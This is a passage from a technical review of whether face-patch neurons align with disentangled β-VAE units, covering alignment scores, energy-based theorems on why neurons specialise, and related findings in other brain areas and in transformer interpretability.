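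Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using 40 values of β from 0.5 to 20 and ten random seeds for each. Every network had 50 latent units, though a large β leaves many of them inactive. The team kept 51 networks that ranked near the top on UDR, the label-free score that is higher for networks whose representations resemble those of others trained from different seeds, and compared them with seven alternatives.

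| Rival model | How it gets its units |
|---|---|
| Active appearance model | hand-placed landmarks, then principal components of shape and appearance |
| VGG-Face | a large network that learned to recognise 2,622 people from 982,803 other photographs |
| Classifier | the β-VAE's own encoder, trained with labels to tell the 2,100 faces apart |
| Autoencoder | reconstructs the images with no penalty on the units |
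| VAE | reconstructs the images with the ordinary penalty, β = 1 |
| PCA | directions of greatest variance in the pixels |
| ICA | independent linear components of the pixels |

Most versions of the competing models had between 10 and 50 units. For VGG-Face, the team used either the principal components of its last hidden layer or a random selection of that layer's units, and also tested all 4,096 units together.

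### From regression weights to an alignment score

Most comparisons of models with brains fit each neuron as a weighted sum of all the model's units. Rotating the model's code doesn't change the accuracy of this fit, so accuracy cannot distinguish code A from code B. The alignment score uses the weights of the fit instead.

For each neuron, Higgins and colleagues used lasso regression, which adds a penalty for large weights and sets many of them exactly to zero. They tried 100 strengths of penalty and chose the sparsest solution whose error was within one standard error of the smallest. Let Rᵢⱼ be the size of the weight from model unit i to neuron j, and Pᵢⱼ its share of neuron j's total weight. The entropy of the shares is

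Hⱼ = −Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

where the logarithm has base D, the number of model units. It is 0 if one unit has all the weight and 1 if every unit has the same weight. The alignment score is a weighted average over neurons,

alignment = Σⱼ ρⱼ(1 − Hⱼ),

in which ρⱼ is neuron j's share of all the weight in the table. This is the completeness score from DCI, with neurons in the place of factors.

Suppose a model has ten units, and one neuron has a single weight of 0.5 while another has two weights of 0.1 each. The first neuron contributes (0.5/0.7) × 1 = 0.71 to the alignment score. The second has an entropy of log₁₀ 2 = 0.30, so it contributes (0.2/0.7) × 0.70 = 0.20, and the score is 0.91. A third neuron that the model cannot predict at all would have no weights, so the score would stay at 0.91.

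The table illustrates the score's properties using the context variable c and the value variable v from the monkeys' task. It assumes no noise and a model with two units.

| Model units | Recorded neurons | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code A: c and v | c and v | 1 |
| Code A: c and v | 159 copies of c | 1 |
| Code A: c and v | one copy of c and 158 neurons unrelated to either unit | 1 |
| Code A: c and v | code B | 0 |
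| Code B | code B | 1 |

The score measures whether a single unit accounts for each neuron that the model can predict. It doesn't measure how many neurons the model explains or whether every unit has a matching neuron. In the last row, the model and brain match perfectly, even though the brain has no neuron for context or value and the model has no unit for either.

The score also depends on D, which Higgins and colleagues define as the total number of units. A neuron that draws equally on three units scores 0.56 if the model has 12 units and 0.72 if it has 50. If D includes the units that a β-VAE has switched off, the β-VAE gets a higher score than a 12-unit model for the same pattern of weights.

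### Alignment with the recorded neurons

Higgins and colleagues estimated how high the score could reasonably go by treating random samples of 10 to 50 neurons as if they were models and comparing each with all 159 neurons. These samples scored below 1. The team attributes this to redundancy, since a neuron outside the sample may resemble several inside it. The β-VAEs scored about as high as the samples, with no reliable difference (p = 0.43). The team infers that each β-VAE's units are equivalent to a similar number of real neurons.

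Failing to find a difference between two scores is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. The samples of neurons also don't set a true ceiling. If each neuron were a noisy copy of one factor, a model with one clean unit per factor would score 1, but a sample with several noisy copies of the same factor would score lower because the weight would be spread among them. Matching the samples therefore shows that β-VAE units predict neurons about as selectively as other neurons do, but not that both consist of pure factors.

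The β-VAEs had a higher average alignment than every rival model, including the active appearance model and all versions of VGG-Face (p < 0.01 in each case). PCA and ICA also scored lower, so the directions of greatest variance in the pixels and their independent linear components do not explain the result. Sparseness alone does not explain it either, because random units as sparse as those of the β-VAE scored significantly lower.

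However, the selection of networks favoured the β-VAE. Higgins and colleagues chose the β-VAEs for their disentanglement, measured by UDR, and the autoencoders and VAEs for meeting their own training objectives. UDR and alignment had a correlation of 0.96 across all 400 β-VAEs, so choosing by UDR was nearly the same as choosing by alignment. UDR uses no neural data, so this isn't circular. But the result is about well-disentangled β-VAEs, and an ordinary VAE chosen by UDR might have done better than the ones in the study.

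The correlation of 0.96 is evidence in its own right, since networks whose units are more reproducible also have units that look more like neurons. Part of the correlation may come from the number of active units. Raising β switches units off, and neither UDR nor alignment penalises a network for missing factors. A network with one active unit would have an alignment of 1 for any neurons it could predict, because no other unit could share the weight. Higgins and colleagues report that the relationship also held among networks with the same β. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since the number of active units can vary between seeds.

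They added two simpler measures. For each neuron, the correlation ratio divides its highest correlation with any informative unit by the sum of its correlations with all of them. The unit proportion is the share of informative units that are the best match for at least one neuron. The β-VAE did better than every other model on both measures, and the general pattern held on 62 faces that were not in the networks' training data.

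The unit proportion partly makes up for the one-way nature of the alignment score, because a model would score low on it if all the neurons matched the same unit. But both measures favour models with fewer informative units. Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.4 with one unit and chance correlations of 0.05 with the rest. Its ratio is 0.42 if there are 12 informative units and 0.14 if there are 50. It is also easier for 159 neurons to cover most of 12 units than most of 50.

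### Mixing the neurons

If the match between neurons and units were a coincidence, mixing the neurons together should not reduce the alignment. Higgins and colleagues made artificial neurons, each a weighted sum of all 159 real ones, and recomputed the alignment. Alignment fell sharply for the β-VAE and for the samples of real neurons, and the β-VAE's score was almost as low as that of the sparse random units.

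This is not a clean test of code A against code B, because the recombination was not a rotation. The researchers drew the weights from a normal distribution, took their absolute values and scaled them to add up to 1. Every artificial neuron was therefore a positively weighted average of the whole population, which made any two of them similar. Even if the real neurons' responses were uncorrelated, two artificial neurons would have an expected correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. A random rotation would have kept the responses uncorrelated and preserved the distances between faces.

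The artificial population is thus a squashed version of the original, with much of its variance along one direction, the average response. The analysis of the artificial data also differed slightly, using three-fold instead of ten-fold cross-validation and not removing uninformative units.

The fall in alignment shows that real neurons are less mixed than an average of everything. But a neuron that combined three factors would also be less mixed than that average, so each neuron could still be modestly mixed. Repeating the analysis with random rotations would test more directly whether the neurons' own axes are special.

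### How much the units explain

A model can have a high alignment score and still explain the neurons poorly. For about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best active appearance model. For the other 90% or so, no single unit explained half as much. Higgins and colleagues present the 10% as support for their claim, and a single unit doing so well is striking. But no single unit captures how most of the neurons respond to faces.

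The whole set of β-VAE units also explained less of the neurons' variance than the sets from the active appearance model, PCA, ICA, the autoencoder or the VAE. The neurons, however, predicted a relatively large share of what the β-VAE units encode. The β-VAE thus seems to learn a small part of what AM encodes and little else. All the figures for explained variance are too low because the team lacked the repeated trials needed to correct for noise.

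Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their few disentangled dimensions cannot describe the whole space of faces. They attribute this to the training set, which had 2,100 images, whereas β-VAEs usually learn from close to a million. With a more suitable set of faces, the same method found at least twice as many dimensions. Whether the additional units would also match single neurons is an open question, and a sceptic could reasonably expect the match to weaken once the easiest factors have been learned.

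### Faces rebuilt from twelve neurons

In the final experiment, the team tried to reconstruct the 62 unseen faces from the neurons. It worked as follows:

1. Use the 2,100 familiar photographs to pair each informative model unit with a different neuron, choosing the set of pairs with the highest overall correlation.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each unit from its one neuron.
3. For an unseen face, predict the units from the recorded neurons and feed the predictions to the model's decoder, which draws the face.

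The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, the VAE 27 and the autoencoder 30. The β-VAE's units were also closer to their true values than those of the other models, although the margin over the autoencoder was small (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). When 300 people ranked the reconstructions of 57 of the faces, they rated those from the β-VAE and the VAE about equally, and those from the autoencoder differently from both.

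The experiment used 12 neurons because the method assigns one neuron to each informative unit and that β-VAE had 12, so the number isn't an estimate of how many neurons a brain needs. The decoder also contributes a great deal, because it has learned what centred frontal faces look like and would produce a plausible face from almost any input. The experiment does show that the pairings between neurons and units carry over to new faces, which chance matches among 159 neurons would not do. The β-VAE's reconstructions also equalled the VAE's with fewer than half the neurons, which is a real advantage.

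### Names for the units

The word "semantic" in the paper's title rests on a survey. For each of 11 units, 300 people watched two faces change as the unit's activity varied, then chose a description from 17 options such as age, gender, smiling and "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of people agreed on the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across units and exceeded 30% for six of them. Some of the disagreement was between near-synonyms, such as hair length and hair density.

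People can therefore name many of the units, but most people chose a label other than the most popular one. A unit may also change more than its label describes. For example, people can agree on "gender" for a unit that makes the face more feminine and also lengthens the hair, although the two can vary separately. For some units, Higgins and colleagues found that answers were split between gender and hair length.

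The photographs also limit the claim. All were greyscale frontal views, centred and cropped, with normal lighting, no beards or hats and no strong expressions, so head angle, lighting and position barely varied. A visual system normally has to separate these from identity. The set combined seven collections, and 913 of its 2,162 images came from a single Chinese database. Attributes such as ethnicity, age and photographic style may therefore vary together, and a unit that tracked that combination would look like a single factor only in these images.

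### Agreement with a model whose axes may be wrong

Even a perfect alignment would not show that neurons carry the true factors of faces. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues implies that a second set of factors, each of which mixes all the true ones, could have produced exactly the same images. If that second set were the real one, the alignment score would be the same, because it depends on the images, the model and the neural responses, but both the β-VAE and the neurons would be entangled.

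The score can show that the brain and the β-VAE use similar axes. One possible reason is that both have found the real factors. Another is that they share a bias, such as the β-VAE's bias toward directions along which images vary strongly around each data point. PCA on the pixels did poorly, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias, because PCA, unlike the β-VAE, cannot follow directions that change from face to face. Testing a disentangling method with a different bias would help distinguish the explanations, but the study didn't include one.

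It is also uncertain whether a match between neurons and model units means that the brain learns as the model does. The active appearance model explains more of the neurons' responses, yet no one proposes that monkeys learn by its method, which relies on landmarks placed on photographs. Higgins and colleagues cautiously call disentangling a "plausible" objective. An earlier preprint, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2020), went further and contrasted the expected result with the "population doctrine", the view that meaningful variables belong to groups of neurons. The published paper describes population and single-unit measures as complementary.

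### Tests of other models and other brain areas

Chang and colleagues compared how well many models explained AM's responses to real faces. The active appearance model beat all the others except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces, which tied with it on some sets of images. Networks trained to recognise individual people did badly, largely because AM neurons respond to things like illumination that such networks learn to ignore. This agrees with one part of the disentangling hypothesis, that the brain keeps information irrelevant to identity. The result doesn't show whether any neurons are dedicated to illumination.

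Research on human brains shows that a population fit can reveal little about single units. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, trained a FactorVAE with 24 units on celebrity photographs and used it to predict fMRI responses in four people, each of whom had viewed about 8,000 faces. They could name what 16 of the units represented. Each prediction was a weighted sum of all the units, and the FactorVAE predicted responses in the face areas about as well as an ordinary VAE whose units had no clear meaning. A canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching directions in two codes, gave a correlation of 0.92 between the two models. The models contained nearly the same information in differently oriented codes, a difference that linear predictions cannot detect. Some of the eight unnamed units also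 predicted responses in the face areas. Because fMRI pools the activity of many neurons, the study could not confirm or refute a claim about single cells.

Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing in the primate brain*, studied the same question in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion. They trained VAEs on simulated patterns of motion across the retina, generated from up to 11 known factors such as the observer's own movement, the point of gaze and the position of a moving object. They could therefore compare the units with both the factors and neurons, which the face study could not do.

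Their best model arranged its 420 latent units in a hierarchy of 21 groups, with each group's distribution depending on the groups before it. It recovered the factors in a sparser and more disentangled form than a VAE without the hierarchy. It also predicted neurons' responses about twice as well as the previous best model, using only a few latent units for each neuron. This supports a link between disentangled units and single neurons outside the face patches. However, the advantage over the non-hierarchical VAE came from the architecture, and the results changed when the team altered which causes of motion were present in the training data.

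### Whether neurons have axes in common

A match with a β-VAE would mean more if the axes of neural populations were similar from one animal to the next. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that compares the tuning of individual neurons, whereas common similarity measures are designed to ignore rotations. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, applied axis-sensitive methods to several types of neural data and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different designs and objectives, and between networks and brains.

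This makes it unlikely that the neurons' axes are an arbitrary rotation, and the claim about face patches requires that they are not. It also weakens the case that the β-VAE is special, because networks with other objectives share axes with brains too. An axis can also be consistent without corresponding to a factor. If every monkey had neurons for c + v and c − v, the axes would agree perfectly across monkeys, but the code would still be code B.

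*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why axes might match without any objective that favours disentangling. Its main theorem concerns two networks of ReLU units, whose output bends where the input crosses zero. If a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's both before and after the ReLU is applied, the bends must occur in the same places, because a linear map cannot move or remove them. Each unit that the task uses must then have a counterpart in the other network, up to scale.

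At least m/d of the units match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest of them that a network of that design can use to solve the task. If a task needs at least 60 of 100 units, at least 60% must match. A harder task requires more units, so fewer can have different axes.

The theorem assumes that the linear conversion is exact, though Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. In real comparisons, the conversion is far from exact. VGG-Face learned a demanding recognition task and still aligned less well with AM than the β-VAE did. But networks of this kind also predict AM poorly when all their units are used together, so they don't meet the theorem's premise. The theorem also doesn't show that the shared axes are factors of variation.

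These comparisons also raise the question of how good a match to expect. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes one-to-one matching of model units to neurons as a particularly stringent test. Yamins and Nayebi mention a standard under which a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than individual brains differ from each other. Higgins and colleagues compared samples of neurons with the pool they came from, so every sampled neuron could be matched to itself. Scoring one monkey's neurons against the other's would be fairer.

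### Neurons that change their preferred axis

The alignment score uses one set of weights for each neuron, which assumes that the neuron's tuning is fixed. Several studies of face patches have since tested this assumption with other images.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* used realistic pictures of macaques in which the eyes, mouth, head and body were swapped between individuals. Neurons in AM and the nearby anterior fundus patch mostly responded to local features, with little selectivity for combinations. Weak selectivity for combinations is expected if neurons sum the separate effects of features. The preference for local parts fits less well with units for age or gender, which alter many parts of a face at once. In natural photographs the parts vary together, so a neuron that responded only to the eyes could still correlate with a gender unit.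 Swapping the parts breaks that correlation, which the photographs in the β-VAE study could not do.

In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how neurons in and around the face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A neuron's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and revealed aspects of its tuning that its responses to faces alone did not. A description such as "this neuron encodes gender" therefore covers only part of what the neuron does.

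Experiments by She and colleagues showed that a neuron's preferred axis also depends on whether the monkey knows the face. They compared responses to 36 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces. In AM, the two kinds of face shared an axis at first, but the axes diverged from about 105 milliseconds after the image appeared. Lowering the contrast of the pictures did not have this effect. Differences in facial features did not explain it either, since it persisted with matched sets of faces. A linear decoder trained on unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces well from the early responses but poorly from the late ones. In terms of abstraction, the late code for facial features generalizes poorly across familiarity.

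Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, reported a larger change within each response. They showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, described the images by 60 features from a network trained to classify objects, and computed each neuron's preferred axes for faces and for objects in successive 20-millisecond windows. At first the two axes agreed and pointed towards face-like images, as a face detector's would. In the middle lateral patch, which lies further back than AM, the axis for faces then reversed along the two main dimensions of the space in 62% of neurons, about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. In AM the axes still agreed at about 100 milliseconds, and the reversal came later, in 57% of neurons. Tuning to finer facial features appeared at the same time as the reversal and improved the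 reconstruction of individual faces. Other objects did not trigger the reversal.

Higgins and colleagues counted all the spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds, so each neuron's measured response mixes activity from before and after the switch. For some neurons, opposite preferences in the two periods would partly cancel. The β-VAE units might match the later, face-specific code better than they match this combined response, or they might match a mixture that the neuron's activity doesn't represent at any one moment. Separate alignment scores for the early and late spikes would distinguish these possibilities, and the existing recordings may contain the necessary timing.

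## Why factors would settle on single neurons

A linear decoder reads codes A and B equally well, so the needs of a downstream readout cannot explain why a neuron, in a face patch or elsewhere, would follow a single factor. Something else must favor the neurons' own axes over a rotated set. In a β-VAE, the encoder does this by adding separate noise to each unit. Whittington and colleagues point instead to the facts that real neurons cannot fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy.

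### The cost of mixing

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each have a mean of 0 and range from −a to a. If code A is rotated by about 37 degrees, one neuron carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and another carries 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. The first neuron's sum is lowest, at −1.4a, when e₁ = −a and e₂ = a. Because the factors are independent, this combination occurs, so the neuron needs a baseline of at least 1.4a to keep its rate from going negative. The second neuron needs the same baseline because its sum is −1.4a when e₁ = e₂ = −a.

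Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average squared firing rate, which equals a neuron's variance plus the square of its baseline. The total variance is 2σ² in both codes, where σ² is the variance of each factor. The squared baselines add 2a² in the aligned code and 2 × (√2a)² = 4a² in the rotated one. For the binary context and value, where a and σ are both 1, the total energy is 4 for the aligned code A and 6 for the rotated code B.

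If rates could be negative, no neuron would need a baseline, and the energy would be 2σ² at every angle. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, make the same point in terms of symmetry. A penalty on squared activity is unchanged by rotation, but the ban on negative rates singles out the neurons' axes.

The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues extends the calculation to any number of neurons and factors. Neuron j has the rate zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ, and the total variance of the population is fixed at C, since otherwise the cheapest population would be silent. With the smallest possible baselines, the energy is

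(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each neuron has at most one non-zero weight. For the two mixed neurons above, the second term is 1.92a², which is the difference between 3.92a² and 2a².

The theorem still allows a population to reach the minimum by using all its variance to encode one factor and leaving the others out. It also assumes that the neurons have direct access to the factors, which no brain has.

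### The corrected second theorem

The second theorem closes both gaps. The network receives data x = De, a linear mixture of the factors, and a linear readout of its activity must rebuild the data exactly. If the following conditions hold, every code with the lowest energy has at most one factor per neuron and represents all the factors:

- The columns of D are at right angles and equally long, so each factor affects the data in its own direction and with equal strength.
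- The squared readout weights add up to a fixed number.
- No firing rate is negative.
- Each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors.

The first condition holds approximately when D is random and there are many measurements and few factors. When strengths are equal, a VAE's noise does not favour any axes, so the earlier argument fails but the energy argument still works. It is also consistent with the limits on learning from unlabelled data, because the mixture is linear and a factor with a bounded range cannot be Gaussian.

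The fourth condition was added in October 2026, when Whittington and colleagues corrected an error that Jacob Zavatone-Veth had found in the 2023 version. The original proof left out activity that does not affect the readout, but neurons can use such activity to avoid negative rates with less energy than a baseline requires. The original also required only that the readout weights be finite, so a network could keep halving its activity and doubling those weights without ever reaching a minimum energy.

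A counterexample in the corrected paper shows why linearity matters. Let both factors be uniform between −1 and 1, and let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron fires in proportion to u when u is positive and is silent otherwise, and a second does the same for −u. Two more neurons encode v in the same way. Subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives u exactly, and no neuron needs a baseline. All four neurons mix both factors, yet the code's energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with equally large readout weights.

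The same trick works with e₁ and e₂ in place of u and v, and the energy is again 2/3. For paired neurons like these, all rotations therefore have the same energy. The theorem covers neurons whose rates ramp up across the whole range of a factor. For nonlinear codes, the evidence comes from experiments.

### Networks trained under the same limits

Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors, penalising negative activity, total activity and large weights. With all three penalties, each hidden unit specialised in one factor, and removing any one penalty brought mixing back. A penalty that favoured sparse activity did not produce specialisation. In networks with five nonlinear hidden layers, every layer specialised when the inputs were linear mixtures. With cubed inputs, the early layers mixed factors and only the later ones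 separated them.

The test closest to the β-VAE literature used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes that vary in six factors. It passed each latent unit's mean through a ReLU and penalised large weights. It added no activity penalty because the VAE's KL term already contains one. MIG rose with the strength of the weight penalty and was generally higher than for any β-VAE in the test. Adding the ReLU to a β-VAE also raised its MIG. Both versions had the same unit-by-unit noise, so the noise cannot account for that improvement.

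The networks with the highest scores also reconstructed the images well, whereas a large β usually blurs the reconstructions. Their scores were competitive with those in the comparison by Locatello and colleagues, and often better. The evidence is limited because each setting was run with only five random seeds, and the seed had a large effect in that earlier comparison.

### Range instead of independence

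Factors in the world are rarely independent. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens for any dataset, whether or not its factors are independent. It calls a disentangled code modular.

Compare one mixed neuron, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, with two pure ones, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. The factors s₁ and s₂ have a mean of 0, and each baseline is as small as it can be. The variance terms are the same on both sides except for the covariance, so the mixed neuron uses less energy when

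b² + 2w₁w₂ Cov(s₁, s₂) < b₁² + b₂².

If both weights are positive and the two factors are sometimes at their minimum together, the mixed neuron needs b = b₁ + b₂, and b² exceeds the right-hand side by 2b₁b₂. A negative covariance can at most cancel this excess. Each factor minus its minimum is never negative, so the average product of these two differences is never negative either, and the covariance term cannot fall below −2b₁b₂. If the two minima never coincide, b can be smaller and mixing may be better. For weights of opposite sign, the same argument depends on whether one factor is ever at its minimum while the other is at its maximum.

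In the next table, each factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1. The mixed neuron encodes the sum or the difference of the two factors, and each pure neuron encodes one factor with a positive or negative sign. In both cases, the table uses the option with the lower penalty. The last column gives the mutual information between the factors.

| Combinations in the data | Energy of two pure neurons | Energy of the mixed neuron | Dependence (bits) |
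|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally often | 3.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
| All nine, but the levels match 90% of the time | 3.33 | 4.20 | 1.02 |
| All except (0, 0) | 3.50 | 5.50 | 0.12 |
| All except (−1, −1) | 2.75 | 2.50 | 0.12 |

Removing the middle combination and removing a corner create the same small dependence between the factors, but mixing them takes less energy only when the corner is missing. With the corner present, the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is −2, so a mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2. Without it, the lowest value is −1 and the neuron needs a baseline of only 1. As long as every corner occurs, pure neurons take less energy even when the dependence is much stronger.

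One mixed neuron cannot replace both pure ones, because its firing rate does not show which factor changed. But a population can move a small part of the code from the pure neurons to a mixed one, which lowers the energy while barely changing the penalty on the weights. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best linear code is modular if and only if pure coding uses strictly less energy for every possible set of weights. This result does not depend on how strongly large weights are penalised.

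They also state the condition geometrically. For two uncorrelated factors that each range from −a to a, the best code is modular when a rubber band stretched around a plot of every combination that occurs would enclose a circle of radius a. The band encloses the circle if the combinations fill a square, even one with a thin slice cut from a corner, but a deeper cut crosses the circle. If the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse. In one of their datasets, removing a single point switched the best code from modular to mixed.

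That sensitivity is partly an artefact of requiring perfect reconstruction, which makes a combination that occurs once count as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very rare combinations. In practice, a corner therefore matters only if it occurs often enough to justify the energy needed to represent it.

### Tests of the range condition

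The theory concerns linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues checked whether nonlinear ones follow the same pattern. One network received images with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the two answers varied independently, each hidden unit specialised in one of them. Removing more combinations from the corners of the set of possible answers caused more mixing, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping the corners caused less mixing than corner cuts that created the same dependence. A nonlinear autoencoder and a network trained on realistic 3D images behaved the same way.

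Dorrell and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction by training recurrent networks to produce two waves at once. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, such as cos t and cos 2t, the waves never reach their minima together, because cos 2t is +1 whenever cos t is −1. Their sum never falls below −1.125, so a neuron that mixes them needs a baseline of only 1.125. The square of that baseline is 1.27, compared with a total of 2 for two separate baselines. As predicted, the networks mixed the waves when one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other. They kept the waves in separate neurons when the ratio was irrational, since the waves then come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and also for ratios such as 3 to 2, where enough of the corners of their joint range remain.

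The biological evidence comes from the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. Its grid cells fire at locations that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor, and its object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict both location and objects, with objects that could appear anywhere. The model developed separate units resembling the two cell types. Without the ReLU, all its units looked alike.

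Two experiments published in 2019 seemed to conflict over whether rewards disturb grid cells. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the firing patterns warped towards rewarded places, while William Butler and colleagues found that the patterns rotated but remained purely spatial. Whittington and colleagues had explained the warping as a loss of independence between place and reward. Dorrell and colleagues object that place and reward were dependent in both experiments. They argue that the results differed because Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, so some combinations of place and reward never occurred. Butler's animals also spent periods foraging for randomly scattered rewards, which made every combination possible.

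To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which rewards appeared only at fixed sites. The units stayed specialised until every room had fixed sites, and then mixed position with reward. The simulation shows that the explanation works in principle, but the theory came after the recordings. An experiment that gradually adds random rewards would test it in animals.

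### Face patches and prefrontal cortex

The range condition suggests a hypothesis for why face-patch neurons might look aligned with single factors while prefrontal neurons look mixed, though none of these studies tested it in either area. Most properties of faces occur in almost every combination. For example, both young and old people can have wide or narrow faces. The joint range is therefore close to rectangular, which makes single-factor neurons more efficient. The ramp-shaped tuning of many face cells also fits the theorem's requirement of linear activity.

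Some combinations of extreme facial properties are rare. Very few children are bald, for example, so the hypothesis predicts that neurons will mix age with baldness more than they mix age with face width. It also assumes that these neurons exist to represent such properties. Whittington and Dorrell caution that researchers studying vision often do not know which algorithm the brain is using, or even which task it is performing.

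In prefrontal cortex, the missing corners could come from variables that are functions of each other. Suppose a population has to supply context (c), value (v) and their agreement (cv) to linear readouts. Only four of the eight combinations can occur, because c and v determine cv. Three pure neurons, each with a rate of 0 or 2, have a total energy of 6. A neuron with the rate 1 + c + v + cv, which is a neuron from code C at twice the rate, fires at 4 when c and v are both +1 and is silent otherwise, so its energy is 4. When a task needs the interaction between two variables as well as the variables themselves, saving energy favours nonlinear mixed selectivity.

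The task Bernardi and colleagues gave their monkeys did require an interaction between image and context. But the hypothesis does not easily explain the mixing they found before each image appeared. Context and the previous trial's value and action occurred in all eight combinations, which should favour pure neurons, yet few neurons were specialised. The mixing would fit the hypothesis if the population also encoded the previous image, because image and context together determine the action, so many combinations never occur.

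The older explanation for mixing is that it makes readout flexible. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that nonlinear mixed selectivity gives a population's activity so many dimensions that a linear readout can learn almost any grouping of the conditions. Dorrell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the mixing in some brain areas, and they add energy efficiency as a second cause. They also warn that some neurons may only appear mixed because the experimenter has missed a relevant variable. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed only one object. To an experimenter who knew of only two objects, the units for the third would have appeared to respond to both.

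Specialised neurons do seem to be more common near the senses, at least in mice. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* reports that Columbia University researchers compared 43 areas of the mouse cortex during a single task. They found specialised responses more often in primary sensory areas and much more varied responses elsewhere. This pattern is compatible with the range hypothesis, but flexible readout could also produce it.

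### Hard tasks and the neurons' axes

Energy may not be necessary to fix the axes. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a hard task can do it, provided that the network has no redundant units. Their theorem about matching ReLU units needs two networks whose activity is already linearly related in neighbouring layers. A second theorem starts only from the final layer and works backwards:

1. Two networks produce final layers that are the same up to a linear map.
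2. Each final layer is a weighted sum of the previous layer's units. If no unit is redundant, the two sums can agree only when the units match one to one.
3. The matched layer then serves as the starting point for the layer before it, and so on towards the input.

The guarantee has exceptions, but only at parameter values so special that a random choice would have zero probability of hitting them. Training does not choose parameters at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it might steer networks towards the exceptions. If the match at the end is imperfect, the guarantee weakens by a factor at each layer, so it may constrain the early layers of a deep network very little. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that real brains have few redundant neurons because redundancy wastes energy, which would make the argument depend on energy again.

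The theorems apply only to units whose nonlinearity affects the next layer. In the four-neuron counterexample to the original energy theorem, the readout subtracts one neuron of each pair from the other, which cancels their nonlinearities. A task that needs only linear sums of the factors therefore doesn't determine how the representation aligns with single neurons. A harder task that uses the nonlinearities can determine this, though it won't necessarily align single neurons with single factors.

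Yamins and Nayebi extend the argument to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They find no preferred axes in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but expect them among the neurons inside each layer. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that about 90% of such neurons in one model have one main function when positive and negative activity count separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds this definition of a single meaning too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.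 The same neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

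## Whether either property delivers generalization to new combinations

Both properties attract interest largely because researchers hope that a system with separate factors can handle combinations it has never encountered. For an abstract format, part of this is true by definition, since CCGP tests a decoder on conditions left out of its training. Disentanglement is defined only by how units depend on factors, so experiments have to test whether it helps with new combinations.

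A disentanglement score also describes only the inputs used to compute it. The encoder may assign the wrong code to an unfamiliar combination, and the decoder, the network that turns a code back into an image, may produce the wrong image from a correct code.

### Learning from fewer examples

Researchers first tested a more modest claim, that disentangled codes reduce the data needed to learn a later task. In their comparison of 12,000 networks, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each network's code. On dSprites and its variants, networks with higher disentanglement scores generally gave more accurate classifiers, but on other datasets, such as the car images, this relationship was weak or absent. Locatello and colleagues add that some scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, and more information would make classifiers more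 accurate whatever the code's format.

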